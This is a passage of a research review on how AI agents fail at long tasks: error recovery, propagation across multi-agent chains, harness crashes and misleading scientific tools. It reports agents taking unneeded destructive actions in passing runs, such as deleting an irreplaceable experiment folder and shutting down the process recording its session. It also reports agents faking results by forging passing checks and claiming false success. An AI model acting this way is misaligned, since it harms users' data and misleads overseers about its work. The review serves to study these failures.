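The 92% figure doesn't prove that responding caused the success. A run with a serious error can hardly succeed unless the agent responds to it, and agents may find it easier to respond on easier tasks. But the successful runs show that agents can repair mistakes, since the agent recovered from at least one error in 71% of them. Successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps, compared with 12 for failed attempts.

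Once recovery had become impossible, agents stopped quickly in only 18% of cases. Repairing the wrong problem took up the most steps after that point, accounting for 39% of them although it occurred in 24% of failed runs. In these runs, the agent had detected that something was wrong but misdiagnosed the cause, so it kept making plausible repairs to something that wasn't broken.

The final step often gives no warning either. Rahman and colleagues report that 84.1% of failed software and terminal runs ended on a step that the annotators had marked as correct. In some of these runs, the agent sensibly submitted its work without knowing that an earlier step had ruined it. The figure also includes every failed run in which the annotators found no mistake at all, and so it counts gradual failures that no label for a single step could reveal. Among failed runs with an identified first mistake,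 about 70% ended on a step marked as correct.

### Evidence that nobody acts on

In many failed runs, the agents had received information that could have corrected them. Wang and colleagues found that in 68 of their 95 runs (72%), evidence against the false belief or wrong action appeared before the final failure. In 32 of those 68 runs, that evidence was already present when the error first arose.

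Agents acted on this contrary evidence in only seven runs. In 41 runs, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged it and continued anyway. For example, one verifying agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. Together, these 60 runs make up 88% of the runs that contained contrary evidence.

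In one web-shopping run from HORIZON, a user wanted the total of the latest cancelled order. The agent opened the order page and read the correct figure, $365.42, but decided to visit the video games section before reporting it. Later, it returned to the order page, read the figure again and went back to the video games. It repeated this until it reached the 60-step limit, without ever giving the answer.

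In 29 of the 95 multi-agent runs, an agent, tool or verifier flagged a problem. Agents responded to some kind of trouble in 34 runs, usually by trying again or making a new plan. None of these responses completely removed the false belief or other faulty state, and only four removed part of it.

The usual problem was that the new plan kept the assumption that had caused the trouble. Suppose an agent wrongly assumes that a company publishes its staff numbers on its website. It searches the site repeatedly and finds nothing, until the orchestrator detects the loop and requests a new plan. That plan tells the agent to try different search terms on the same site. The orchestrator may treat the changed action as progress, but the agent will soon be stuck again. To escape, it has to question whether the figure is on the site. Wang and colleagues found this pattern in the system with the orchestrator,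 which was better at detecting loops than at resolving them.

The finding that no response worked partly reflects how Wang and colleagues chose their cases. They included only failed runs and recorded the earliest fault in each whose effects reached the failure. If an agent had completely corrected a false belief, the run might have succeeded and been left out, or they would have recorded a different fault. In most of the 11 runs where Claude chose a later step than the human labelers did, the agent had repaired the error the labelers marked and failed because of another one. The study therefore shows how unsuccessful responses fail, but not how often agents correct themselves.

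Claude also had an advantage over the agents it was assessing, because it could read the whole run before deciding which observation mattered. An agent in the middle of a task has to pick that observation from many without knowing how the run will end.

Zhao and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 only the opening part of each of 600 runs, half of them successful, and asked whether the run had already passed the point of no return. The model caught 18% of the runs that were past that point when given only the task's name, and 29% when also given the task's main requirements. Its warnings were right 82% of the time, but it gave a warning before the point of no return in fewer than 9% of failed runs.

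The requirements helped most with errors that look like normal work. An agent building a website in the wrong folder runs much the same commands as one working in the right folder. A monitor can recognise the mistake only if it is given the correct location for the site.

### Failures in the software around the model

In the Who&When runs, Wang and colleagues repeatedly saw the orchestrator crash after the provider's content filter rejected its request to the language model. The harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written.

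They used an ordinary text search to look for this crash in all 184 runs, so the result doesn't depend on Claude's judgement. The crash appeared in 26 of the 58 runs of the system with the orchestrator and in none of the other 126. Of those 26 runs, 25 ended with an answer from the harness. In 21 of those 25, the human labellers blamed an agent other than the orchestrator, most often the one that browsed the web.

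Those labels may still be right, because an agent may have ruined the run before the crash. Wang and colleagues recorded the crash as a second, independent fault in eight of the runs they analysed. But a benchmark that scores the printed answer no longer measures only what the agents did. Improving the web-browsing agent would not stop the content filter from ending the run.

Benchmark runs also last minutes or hours, whereas some agents run continuously for months. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes eight weeks of failures in a personal assistant that Wu designed and operates. The assistant runs about 40 scheduled jobs and sends the results to its user through messaging apps. Wu documented 22 incidents in which part of the system was failing while every automatic check reported that it was healthy. These failures stayed hidden for 13 hours to 60 days.

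In one incident, a nightly job used a language model to look for connections across about 290 notes. A malformed character in some text from the web broke one of the job's requests, which returned an error message. A logging mistake then stored this message where the program expected a summary of the notes. When the model tried to combine the summaries, it received error messages instead and wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", referring to a company that hosts AI models. No such crisis had happened. The system sent the analysis to the user in a routine digest.

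An error message that would have alerted a person became source material for an article. Wu calls this behaviour "fail-plausible". The most important fix sent diagnostic messages to a separate output, so the program could no longer treat them as data.

Only four of the 22 incidents involved fabricated content, and in one of those an ordinary script produced it after the language model had failed to respond. Most of the others were familiar software problems, such as a job that nobody had added to the schedule or an error message that no longer included the cause after passing between programs. The longest incident was a backup that failed for 60 days. The operating system was also blocking the tools that Wu used to investigate it, so they returned nothing, and the system recorded this as normal. The agent at the simulated factory had made the same mistake with an empty table.

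A person reading the assistant's output discovered about 70% of the incidents. The system had 4,286 unit tests and 827 other checks, but the 70% figure isn't a fair comparison between people and tests, because a problem that a test caught immediately would not have counted as a silent failure. Wu reviewed 15 of the incidents and found that the checks existing at the time could not have fully caught any of them. For 13 of the 15, checks added afterwards would block at least half of failures of the same kind.

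The study shows that a mistake can stay hidden for much longer in a system that runs continuously than in a benchmark task that ends after 30 steps. But it covers only one system, with an unusually attentive operator, and can't show how common such failures are elsewhere. It also leaves out any failures that nobody had yet discovered. Wu and Claude, which helped to build the system, classified the incidents themselves.

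### Damage in runs that pass

A successful result can also hide serious mistakes. Rahman and colleagues had language-model judges look for unsafe actions in every run, including the solved ones. The main judge found 65 such actions. The largest groups were 19 overwritten files, 17 deletions of data and 13 destroyed databases. None was necessary for the task, three quarters were irreversible, and the agent almost never acknowledged the risk.

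In one run, an agent was building a software project when the disk filled up. It deleted the largest folder it could find, finished the project and passed. The folder had contained the only copy of a long experiment, so the deletion destroyed weeks of computation. Another agent shut down the process recording its session, and the benchmark still scored the task as solved.

Only 3 to 14 of roughly 1,150 solved runs, depending on the judge, included an irreversible, destructive action. The annotators' step labels would not have revealed most of the 65 unsafe actions, since 54% occurred in steps marked as correct. Those labels record whether a step leads away from a solution, so a step that deletes someone else's experiment to free disk space could be marked as correct.

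Some agents also faked their results. Rahman and colleagues found agents that wrote placeholder solutions, simulated a finished run or forged a passing check, most often in open-ended scientific tasks with no automatic check. At least one fabricated result passed. Zhao and colleagues found fabricated claims of success in 26% of failed terminal runs. In 84% of those cases, the fabrication began at or after the point of no return, so it was usually a response to the failure rather than its cause.

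## Does one mistake cause the next?

Agents are much more likely to make a mistake right after another mistake. In Rahman and colleagues' step-by-step labels, the error rate in software repair was 3.0% after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one, about 14 times as high. In terminal tasks, it was 5.3% after a correct step and 58.1% after a wrong one, about 11 times as high.

In a simple model of this pattern, each step is either correct or wrong, and the probability of each depends only on the step before. If a wrong step is followed by another wrong step with probability q, a streak of wrong steps lasts 1/(1 − q) steps on average. Rahman and colleagues don't report streak lengths, but their rates imply an average of 1/(1 − 0.404), or about 1.7 steps, in software repair and 1/(1 − 0.581), or about 2.4 steps, in terminal tasks.

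Agents therefore return to correct steps quickly, yet most runs still fail after a first mistake. This can happen because each step is judged on the evidence the agent had at the time. Suppose an agent accidentally deletes half the rows of a table and then misreads the row count. Its next ten steps could all count as correct because they are sensible ways to analyse the table it now has, but the answer would still be wrong. For this reason, Rahman and colleagues count a run as recovered only if it solves the task.

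### Three explanations for the same pattern

Mistakes could cluster for at least three reasons. A mistake may leave a file, a database or the agent's notes in a wrong state that later steps start from. The model may imitate the errors in its own context, which Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Or mistakes may cluster only because some tasks are hard, without one mistake affecting another.

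Difficulty alone could produce nearly the whole effect. Suppose an agent gets 1% of steps wrong in nine tenths of its runs and 50% wrong in the rest, all runs are equally long, and no step influences any other. Across all runs, the step after a correct one would be wrong 3.6% of the time, and the step after a wrong one 43% of the time. These figures are close to the real ones for software repair.

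The language-model judge in the Rahman study classified many mistakes as consequences of earlier ones, but only by reading finished transcripts. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that such labels can't distinguish a cause of failure from something that merely occurs alongside it. They propose stopping a run partway, saving the environment, changing only the history that the agent sees and letting the agent continue. If its behaviour changes, the history was responsible. Repairing the environment instead tests whether the state left by earlier steps was responsible.

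Two other designs isolate smaller parts of a run. *ReplayRCA* (2026) restores the environment to the moment before one action, substitutes a different action and lets the same agent finish the task five times. Because a second attempt may succeed by luck, it compares the results with five continuations from the original action. *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026) gives the agent an outdated or blank observation without changing the environment.

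Restoring a run exactly is difficult. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment whose tools failed at random. The restored copies matched the saved data exactly, but then departed from the original run in 9 cases when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 cases when they failed 20% of the time, because the saved data left out the position of the random number generator. The copies all agreed with one another, so comparing them would not have revealed the problem.

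### Comparing runs of the same task

Comparing several runs of one model on the same task removes differences in task difficulty. *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) used this approach on Toolathlon, a benchmark in which 22 models attempted 108 tasks three times each. In 515 combinations of model and task, the model succeeded in some runs and failed in others.

For each task, Lee listed the tools used in more than half of the successful runs. Agents were 22.7 percentage points more likely to call an unlisted tool if their previous call was also to an unlisted tool. Lee compared calls within the same run, so this gap doesn't come from mixing easy runs with hard ones.

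However, calling an unlisted tool isn't necessarily a mistake. The gap was 24.7 points in failed runs, but it was still 20.7 points in successful ones. An agent that opens an unusual application will often make several calls to it in a row, whether or not opening it was a good idea.

Lee also found that successful and failed runs used similar tools for at least the first half of a task and diverged only later. Lee takes this as evidence that agents drift gradually and that a single early mistake doesn't decide the outcome. But the measure records only the names of tools, so it would miss an early mistake such as working in the wrong folder. Lee acknowledges that some unmeasured feature of a run could affect both its choice of tools and its success.

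Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, try to infer whether errors are correlated from success rates alone. They ran ten open models on 396 tasks, with 23,392 runs in total. In the standard harness, average success fell from 76% on tasks that take a person up to five minutes to 52% on tasks that take at least two hours. They argue that success fell faster than it would if errors were independent, so errors must be positively correlated. For example, Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of short tasks. If long tasks have four times as many steps, independent errors would give a success rate of 0.758⁴, or 33%, but the model completed only 22% of them.

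Most of the paper's models don't fit this argument. By the same calculation, eight of the ten did better on long tasks than they would have if their errors were independent.

Positive correlation between mistakes would also make runs without mistakes more common, because the same number of mistakes would fall in fewer runs. If an agent fails each of two steps with probability ε, it gets both right with probability (1 − ε)² + C, where C is the covariance between the two failures. C is positive when failures tend to occur together. In the two-state chain for software repair, about 4.8% of steps are wrong in the long run. If those mistakes were independent, 23% of 30-step runs would contain none, compared with 39% under the clustering that Rahman and colleagues observed.

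When success falls faster than expected, the more likely reasons are that errors become more frequent as a task gets longer, as in Zhao's arithmetic experiment, or that longer tasks are harder at every step. Khanal and colleagues report results that fit the second reason. GLM-4.5 Air failed before finishing even the first part of the task in 1% of runs on short tasks and 25% on the longest. The decline also varied by type of work, with average partial-credit scores falling from 0.90 to 0.44 in software engineering but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing.

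Khanal and colleagues also looked for "meltdowns", in which an agent stops making coherent progress. Their detector flags a run when the mix of tools in the last few calls becomes unusually varied. It flagged DeepSeek V3, one of the best models in the study, in 19% of the longest tasks, but flagged most weak models in none of them. The researchers suggest this is because stronger models try more ambitious strategies. But the detector would miss an agent that keeps repeating one call, because repetition makes the mix less varied. The low rates for weak models therefore don't show that those models kept making progress.

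### Rewriting the model's history

Sinha and colleagues tested imitation directly with their running-total task, in which a model looks up one word per turn and adds its number to a total. They replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, chose what share of them would be wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. To separate new errors from inherited ones, they counted an answer as correct if the model updated the previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong. For example, if the history gave a total of 45 when it should have been 40, and the next word was worth 7, then 52 counted as correct.

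When the history contains no errors, any drop in accuracy between the first turn and turn 100 must come from the longer context. Most models did get somewhat worse. When Sinha and colleagues kept the number of turns the same and raised the share of wrong answers in the history, accuracy fell further, so the wrong answers themselves also led to more mistakes.

Larger models handled long histories better than smaller models did, but they were no better at handling errors in those histories. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but their accuracy fell as the share of errors in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this is a side effect of training models to produce the most likely continuation of a text. After a long series of wrong answers, another wrong answer is a likely continuation.

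With thinking turned on, Qwen3 models reason at length before answering, and their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to complete the task instead of continuing the pattern, or that the models may treat each turn separately because their earlier reasoning is no longer in the context. The models' reasoning didn't refer back to previous answers. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step did not remove the effect of earlier mistakes.

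Prompting models to recheck the total at every turn had mixed results. Gemma 3 models improved at first, but the extra text filled their context sooner, and their accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly benefited and sometimes made new errors while rechecking.

Keeping only the most recent turns in the context helped more. This works here because a model needs only the latest total from earlier turns, but an agent that lost its early turns might lose the user's instructions. It also shortens the context, so removing errors may not account for all of the improvement.

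The task is much simpler than an agent's work, with one correct action per turn, no tools and no benefit from repairing an earlier total. Sinha and colleagues also examined annotated failures from three agent benchmarks, looking for agents that kept repeating earlier mistakes. They judged that about 20% of failures in GAIA (general research questions), 33% in WebShop (online shopping) and 48% in ALFWorld (household tasks in a text simulation) resembled self-conditioning. An agent may also keep repeating mistakes because it can't solve the task, so these percentages are not estimates of how often imitation causes failure.

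### Wrong answers to the same problem

Later experiments show that errors in their context can affect reasoning models too. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models puzzles and problems in mathematics, science and code. Each model tried the problems from scratch, then again with one or two wrong solutions in the prompt and an instruction to check them first.

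Most of the open models lost roughly 10 to 20 percentage points on the mathematics problems. GPT-OSS-20B fell further, from 52% to 19% on problems from AIME 2025, a US competition. The leading models lost less. With one wrong solution in the prompt, GPT-5 lost about 6 points on two of the four mathematics sets and barely changed on the other two, while Gemini 3 Pro lost 3 to 4 points on two sets and nothing on the others. These sets had only 10 to 21 problems each, so the small drops are uncertain.

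Telling models that the solution was wrong did not remove the effect. In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers to make 24, so researchers can compare the structure of two answers exactly. After seeing a wrong solution, models gave answers that resembled its structure more than their answers from scratch did. This suggests they were partly copying its approach, not just struggling with a longer prompt.

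In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) put wrong answers into conversations with GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, either as the model's own earlier reply or as the user's suggestion. Performance fell by 38% on spatial mathematics and 40% on coding. In small open models, performance fell by at least another 14% when the same mistake appeared five times instead of once. The user never said the earlier answers were wrong, whereas an agent might learn of a mistake from an error message or a failed test.

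These results don't necessarily contradict those of Sinha and colleagues. In the running-total task, each turn brings a new sum, so a reasoning model can ignore its old answers. In the later experiments, the wrong answer is to the same problem the model is trying to solve. Agents face both situations, since a tool call may start something new or retry something that just failed.

The wrong solutions in the Cheng experiment came from a few open models, so most of the models tested were given another model's errors. Whether a model made the error itself seems to matter. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which models openly corrected a wrong claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it appeared in a user message, a tool result or a memory entry than when the identical claim appeared in their own thoughts.

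In ordinary conversations, removing a model's own words makes much less difference. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) took 2,973 conversations in which a simulated user had revealed a task piece by piece. They replaced each of the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again. Across five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, scores rose by an average of only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a subset of 264 conversations, filler of the original length helped as much as the single word, so the gain didn't come from a shorter history. Removing all the replies also removes useful work, which may be one reason the average gain was small.

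Li and colleagues then replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations where the model had done worse than when it received the whole task at once. At least one replacement improved the result in 64% of these conversations, but most replacements changed nothing. With about six attempts per conversation, some conversations would have improved by luck. But in a check with one model, Qwen3-14B, replacing replies still helped more than rerunning the conversation, so a few earlier replies can do real damage.

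### Inheriting a wrong result

Even a model that never imitated its own errors would have to work with their consequences. The ChainSWE benchmark measures this effect by having coding agents fix several bugs in the same project. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when they started each fix from a correct version of the code, but 36.5% when they inherited the code left by earlier repairs. ChainSWE attributes 48% of the later failures to this inherited code.

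Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, followed false numbers through a chain of four agents that write financial reports. A researcher extracts figures from company filings, an analyst calculates changes and ratios, a writer turns them into prose, and a reviewer checks that the report is consistent. Only the researcher sees the filings. Singh and Pawar altered 346 numbers in the researcher's output across 140 questions, changing amounts by 15–40% and percentages by 3–12 points.

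In one example, a researcher agent reports Boeing's cost of sales as $71.2 billion when the true figure is $63.1 billion. The analyst agent calculates a year-on-year increase from the wrong figure, the writer blames the increase on supply chain disruptions, and the reviewer approves the report. The analyst's arithmetic is correct, so the error spreads even though the later agents are no more error-prone than before.

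The false numbers also became harder to detect. GPT-4o, working without the filings, flagged 72% of them in the researcher's output, 60% in the analyst's, 53% in the writer's and 51% in the reviewer's. The detection rate of a program that compared numbers with reference figures fell from 92% to 67%. Singh and Pawar say that 24% of the false numbers survived undetected in the final report, but some of these may have dropped out of the text. In a second version of the chain, which used Gemini 2.5 Flash, about 39% of the false numbers had disappeared by the end of the chain without any checks.

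For this second version, Singh and Pawar also found that an automatic check missed 24.6% of false numbers at the handoff from researcher to analyst, 48.3% from analyst to writer, and 89.3% from writer to reviewer. They conclude that a false number is almost impossible to recover once it is part of the prose.

The last figure exaggerates the problem. The rates appear to be shares of all 346 numbers, but only about 70% were still in the text at the second check and 25% at the third, partly because earlier checks had removed others. By a rough estimate, the three checks missed 22%, 26% and 57% of the false numbers still in the text. Detection gets harder, but much less steeply than it appears from the published rates.

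In Singh and Pawar's study, 23.1% of false numbers got past all three checks, more than twice the 10.6% they predicted by multiplying the checks' individual escape rates. The prediction was too low because the later checks mostly caught numbers that the first had already caught. Multiplying the rates works only if a number that escapes one check is no more likely than any other to escape the next. The final reports contained 16.2% of the false numbers, because some that escaped the checks dropped out of the text anyway.

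With a single check after the last agent, 58.4% of the false numbers survived, compared with 16.2% with checks between agents. Singh and Pawar attribute the difference to timing alone, but the final check could only flag errors, whereas the checks between agents could also pass corrections to the next agent. The experiment therefore shows the combined benefit of checking early and correcting the errors found, but not how much each contributed.

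## What is different when the tools are scientific?

A wrong input to a scientific tool is often still valid. Almost any string that follows the rules of SMILES, the notation for writing molecules as text, describes a possible molecule. If an agent passes a specialist tool the wrong string, the tool will usually process it correctly and return a precise answer about the wrong molecule.

*ChemToolAgent* (Yu, Baker and colleagues, 2024; first titled *Tooling or Not Tooling?*) describes an agent that builds on ChemCrow and has 29 tools. In one test, the agent had to convert 50 systematic chemical names into SMILES. With GPT-4o as its model, it produced 50 valid strings, but only 32 matched the reference molecule. A schema that required valid SMILES would have accepted the 18 wrong ones.

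### Spearmint and caraway

Carvone, a common flavouring, has two mirror-image forms. Like a left and a right hand, they have the same parts connected in the same way, but no rotation turns one into the other. (R)-carvone smells of spearmint and (S)-carvone of caraway. Their SMILES strings differ by a single character:

- spearmint: `CC1=CC[C@H](CC1=O)C(=C)C`
- caraway: `CC1=CC[C@@H](CC1=O)C(=C)C`

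The @ signs record handedness. A single @ means that, viewed from the atom written just before the bracket, the bracketed atom's other neighbours run anticlockwise in the order written, and @@ means that they run clockwise.

Suppose a user wants the spearmint form, but a name lookup returns the caraway string. The agent then runs three checks, using tools that ChemToolAgent has. The formula tool returns C₁₀H₁₄O and the weight tool returns about 150, and both results are right for either form. The agent then compares the string with one from a paper on spearmint oil, and the similarity tool returns 1, the highest possible score.

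That score comes from molecular fingerprints. The software describes the surroundings of each atom out to a small distance and turns these descriptions into a set of features. If two molecules have feature sets A and B, their Tanimoto similarity is

T = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

the number of features they share divided by the number that occur in either. If the fingerprint leaves out handedness, the two forms of carvone have identical feature sets and T = 1. RDKit, a widely used open-source chemistry library, leaves it out by default (`includeChirality=false`), and the older RDKit fingerprint function has the same default.

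Some tools present a similarity score of 1 as proof that two molecules are identical. ChemMCP's *MoleculeSimilarity* (2025), from the toolkit published with ChemToolAgent, offers its score as a way to check for identity. A similar tool on Hugging Face (2024) returns "Input Molecules Are Identical" whenever the score is 1. With RDKit's default fingerprint, either tool would report that the carvones in spearmint and caraway are the same molecule.

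All three checks measure properties that mirror images share, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation that the molecule is the right one. They would have caught many other mistakes, such as an extra carbon atom, which changes both the formula and the weight. Comparing the two strings in a standard form that keeps the @ signs would have revealed this mistake. If the agent orders a sample instead, the buyer will notice the smell of caraway, but with most molecules a mix-up is harder to notice.

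### Bad inputs and bad outputs

Bran and colleagues warn about giving tools garbage inputs, and also point out that an inaccurate tool can lead good reasoning to a wrong conclusion. Yu and colleagues reviewed their agent's mistakes with a chemistry expert and found examples of both problems.

In one exam question, the agent had to find the frequency difference between two carbon-13 signals on a 600 MHz spectrometer. It used Python to multiply the difference of 51.2 parts per million by 600 MHz and got 30.72 kHz. The multiplication was correct, but 600 MHz is the frequency at which hydrogen resonates in that spectrometer. Carbon-13 resonates at about a quarter of that, so the right answer was 7.73 kHz. Running the calculation in Python could not reveal the mistake, because the agent had entered only the numbers.

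In another question, the agent had to say which of fluorine, silicon, oxygen and calcium has the lowest electron affinity, a measure of how much energy an atom releases when it gains an electron. It began with the correct trend across the periodic table, then ran a web search to check. The search tool returned silicon, with a plausible figure in kilojoules. The agent dropped its own reasoning and answered silicon, but the right answer was calcium.

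Bad inputs can also push an agent towards a weaker tool. Asked about the side effects of two drugs used in eye drops, the agent added the word "SMILES:" to the front of a valid SMILES string. The side-effect predictor rejected it with a clear error message, but the agent assumed the molecule was the problem and made the same mistake with a second tool, which also rejected the input. The agent then described the structure in words to a general-purpose language model, but named the wrong type of ring. The language model replied with general warnings about such compounds, and the agent relied on these to answer "yes", which was wrong.

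### Why a prediction is hard to doubt

Many specialist tools are machine-learning models trained on known molecules. They tend to be less reliable on molecules unlike the ones they were trained on, but they return a number in the same format either way.

A random forest returns an ordinary-looking value even for a molecule unlike anything in its training data. Each of its many decision trees uses the molecule's features to place it in a group of training molecules, even if none is a close match, and returns the group's average. The forest then averages the trees' results. If every training molecule absorbs light most strongly between 300 and 400 nanometres, the forest can't predict 550 for a new one, whatever its structure.

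ChemCrow used a random forest to help find a new chromophore, a molecule that absorbs light of a particular colour. It cleaned a dataset, trained the model and proposed a molecule for a target of 369 nanometres. When chemists made the molecule, its strongest absorption was at 336 nanometres. Bran and colleagues reasonably count this as a success, because the molecule was new and absorbed near the target. The 33-nanometre gap could be ordinary prediction error or a sign that the molecule was too unlike the training data. No one, including GPT-4, could have told which from the prediction alone.

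An agent's model often knows too little to judge what a scientific tool returns, especially on the tasks where it most needs the tool. In Yu and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o without tools could not give the reference starting materials for any of 50 target molecules, so it has little basis for questioning the ones a planning tool proposes.

A general warning doesn't solve this problem, because it gives the agent no information about whether a particular prediction is wrong. In one run, a toxicity predictor gave a molecule a 7.85% chance of being toxic, and its output included a warning that neural-network predictions may be inaccurate. The agent sensibly checked with a second tool, which searches the PubChem database and has a language model answer from the results. The second tool contradicted the predictor, and the agent accepted the second tool's answer, but the predictor was right.

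### When specialist tools help

Yu and colleagues compared ChemToolAgent with the same language models working alone. The specialised tasks in the table have 50 examples each, and the exam sets have 70 to 223 questions.

| Task | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with tools | Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convert a systematic name to SMILES | 0% | 64% | 10% | 68% |
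| Predict the product of a reaction | 12% | 78% | 22% | 80% |
| Propose starting materials | 0% | 42% | 0% | 42% |
| School and college questions | 80.5% | 71.0% | 76.7% | 70.0% |
| College calculations | 60.7% | 60.1% | 60.7% | 65.9% |
| Graduate-level questions | 40.5% | 33.8% | 52.3% | 45.9% |

Tools removed most of the errors that GPT-4o made alone when predicting reactions. These tools were specialist models, and the agent made them easier to use but not more accurate. Without a language model, they scored 78% on reaction products and 42% on starting materials, the same as the agent with GPT-4o.

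The error analysis supports this. On the specialised tasks, tools caused over 99% of the agent's 102 errors, mostly because the predictors were imperfect. On the school and college questions, reasoning caused over 90% of the 64 errors. In one, the agent correctly calculated that a reaction needed 0.00585 moles of bromine and that about 0.0063 moles were available, but then wrongly concluded that the bromine would run out first.

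Yu and colleagues suggest that choosing tools and interpreting their output distracts the model from the question, but the drop on exam questions may be partly avoidable. With five worked examples in the prompt, Claude scored 82.9% on the school and college questions with tools and 78.6% without. GPT-4o still did slightly worse with tools. Both models date from 2024, and this set had only 70 questions, so the exact differences matter less than the contrast with the specialised tasks.

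In ChemCrow's own evaluation, expert chemists strongly preferred its answers to those of GPT-4 alone, especially on harder tasks. GPT-4 did better only on easier tasks, such as explaining how to make DEET or paracetamol, which it could largely do from memory.

The robot's four successful syntheses and the new chromophore also support the use of tools. They are the most direct evidence available, because a laboratory result doesn't depend on a reader finding the answer convincing.

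A laboratory test can still miss the same errors as the software. Two of the three catalysts that ChemCrow made have mirror-image forms, though DEET does not. Mass spectrometry and ordinary nuclear magnetic resonance give the same results for both forms, so telling them apart takes a different measurement, such as how a sample rotates polarised light.

### Results that agents don't use

Good tools don't help an agent that ignores their results. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 25,000 runs of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B in eight areas of science. The tasks ranged from simulating molecules to working out which ions a solution contains. In 68% of the runs analysed, the agent gathered evidence but didn't use it. The agent revised a belief in response to contrary evidence in 26% of them,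 and used several independent tests of the same hypothesis in only 7%.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models in the study, assigned the labels on which these figures are based. The figures are also a poor predictor of whether an agent will fail. Agents ignored evidence in 82% of runs on procedural tasks, where they scored best, and in 60% of runs on tasks that required them to form and test hypotheses. In a procedural task, evidence that an agent ignored may not have mattered.

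The study's scores are clearer evidence of a problem. Agents were best at retrieving information, worse at carrying out procedures and reasoning, and worst at validating results. Two experts who annotated runs by hand found the same pattern. When agents had to identify ions or work out a structure from its spectra, they had less than a 5% chance of succeeding in all of four to six attempts.

Ríos-García and colleagues also gave agents the opening steps of an earlier successful run. On a machine-learning task, just one or two steps improved the results. On the ion and spectra tasks, agents improved only when they received almost the whole run. A good start therefore helps less when the agent still has to interpret new evidence at every stage.

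The researchers conclude that the language model matters far more than the software around it, called the harness. In their statistical model, the language model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success, and the harness accounted for 1.5%. However, they compared only two simple harnesses, so one with better checks might still make a difference.

### From single questions to whole studies

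BixBench, the source of the biology runs that Rahman and colleagues annotated, tests how well agents answer questions by analysing real biological data. Zhang writes in *Skill-Augmented Frontier Agents Nearly Saturate BixBench-Verified-50* that the original study reported only 17% to 21% accuracy for leading agents. Researchers later removed or rewrote ambiguous questions to produce a set of 50, and newer agents scored almost perfectly on it.

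Better models and better questions each account for some of this improvement. On the original benchmark, Rahman and colleagues report 50.1% for single attempts, and LLM Stats (2026), a website that collects scores, listed GPT-5.5 at 80.5% in June. These results come from different models and test conditions, so they don't form a single trend.

The newest version, *BixBench3* (Koch, Wassie and colleagues, 2026), tests much longer work, using 20 tasks built from published studies. An agent receives the raw data, a research objective and instructions on which methods to use, and must produce the files behind the study's results, such as tables of gene activity. An average run took 6.8 hours and 695 turns, compared with five tool calls for ChemCrow's DEET synthesis.

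A program compared the 138 files from each model with the published versions. The best of 13 models, GPT-5.6 Sol, reproduced 48% of the files closely enough to preserve their main biological meaning. By October 2026, Gemini 4 Argon led the leaderboard on Edison Scientific's *BixBench3* (2026) page with 52%, and Claude Fable 5.1 was second with 51.5%.

Averaged across models, agents reproduced 30% of the files that came directly from raw data, 44% of those one analysis further on, and 24% of those at least two further on. If errors simply accumulated, the rate should fall at each step. Koch and colleagues suggest that early errors may accumulate in the longest chains, which is plausible but doesn't explain the rise from 30% to 44%. That rise may occur because small deviations in a first file often make no difference to the next one, or because the middle group contains more files from easy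 tasks.

Agents also did worse on tasks with more data, scoring 36% on those with less than 100 gigabytes of raw data and 10% on larger ones. Many low scores had little to do with biology. GPT-5.5 read the records of all 260 runs and tagged the ways they had failed. Stopping too early and repeating failed commands were each at least twice as common in the lowest-scoring runs as in the whole set.

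Badly configured scientific methods were less common in those lowest-scoring runs. Koch and colleagues think this is because an agent can only misconfigure a method if it gets far enough to use one. As agents get better at finishing, scientific mistakes may therefore make up a larger share of the remaining failures. Experts rated 25 output files to help set the pass mark, but they didn't check these tags.

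Other biology benchmarks also show large differences between tasks. In November, Claude Sonnet 5.5 ranked first on Vals AI's *BioMysteryBench* (2026), which tests complete investigations of biological data, with a score of 81% and an average run time of 18 minutes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports that the model scored 37% on GeneBench-Pro, which requires 3 to 13 statistical decisions that depend on one another. An agent that does well in one kind of biological analysis can still fail most tasks in another, though these scores don't show what went wrong.

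### An expert audit of an AI scientist

Kosmos, a system from Edison Scientific, does more than follow a set method. Given a dataset and a broad objective, it spends up to 12 hours analysing data, reading papers and forming hypotheses, then writes reports. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) had expert scientists check 102 statements from three of these reports. The experts did not see the code or papers that Kosmos had cited, so they had to repeat the analysis or search the literature themselves.

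They found 79.4% of the statements accurate, including 85.5% of those based on data analysis, 82.1% of those based on the literature and 57.9% of those that combined or interpreted findings. Judging from the percentages, the last group contained only 19 statements, 11 of them accurate. Even if the statements were independent, the true rate for that group could plausibly be from about 36% to 77%.

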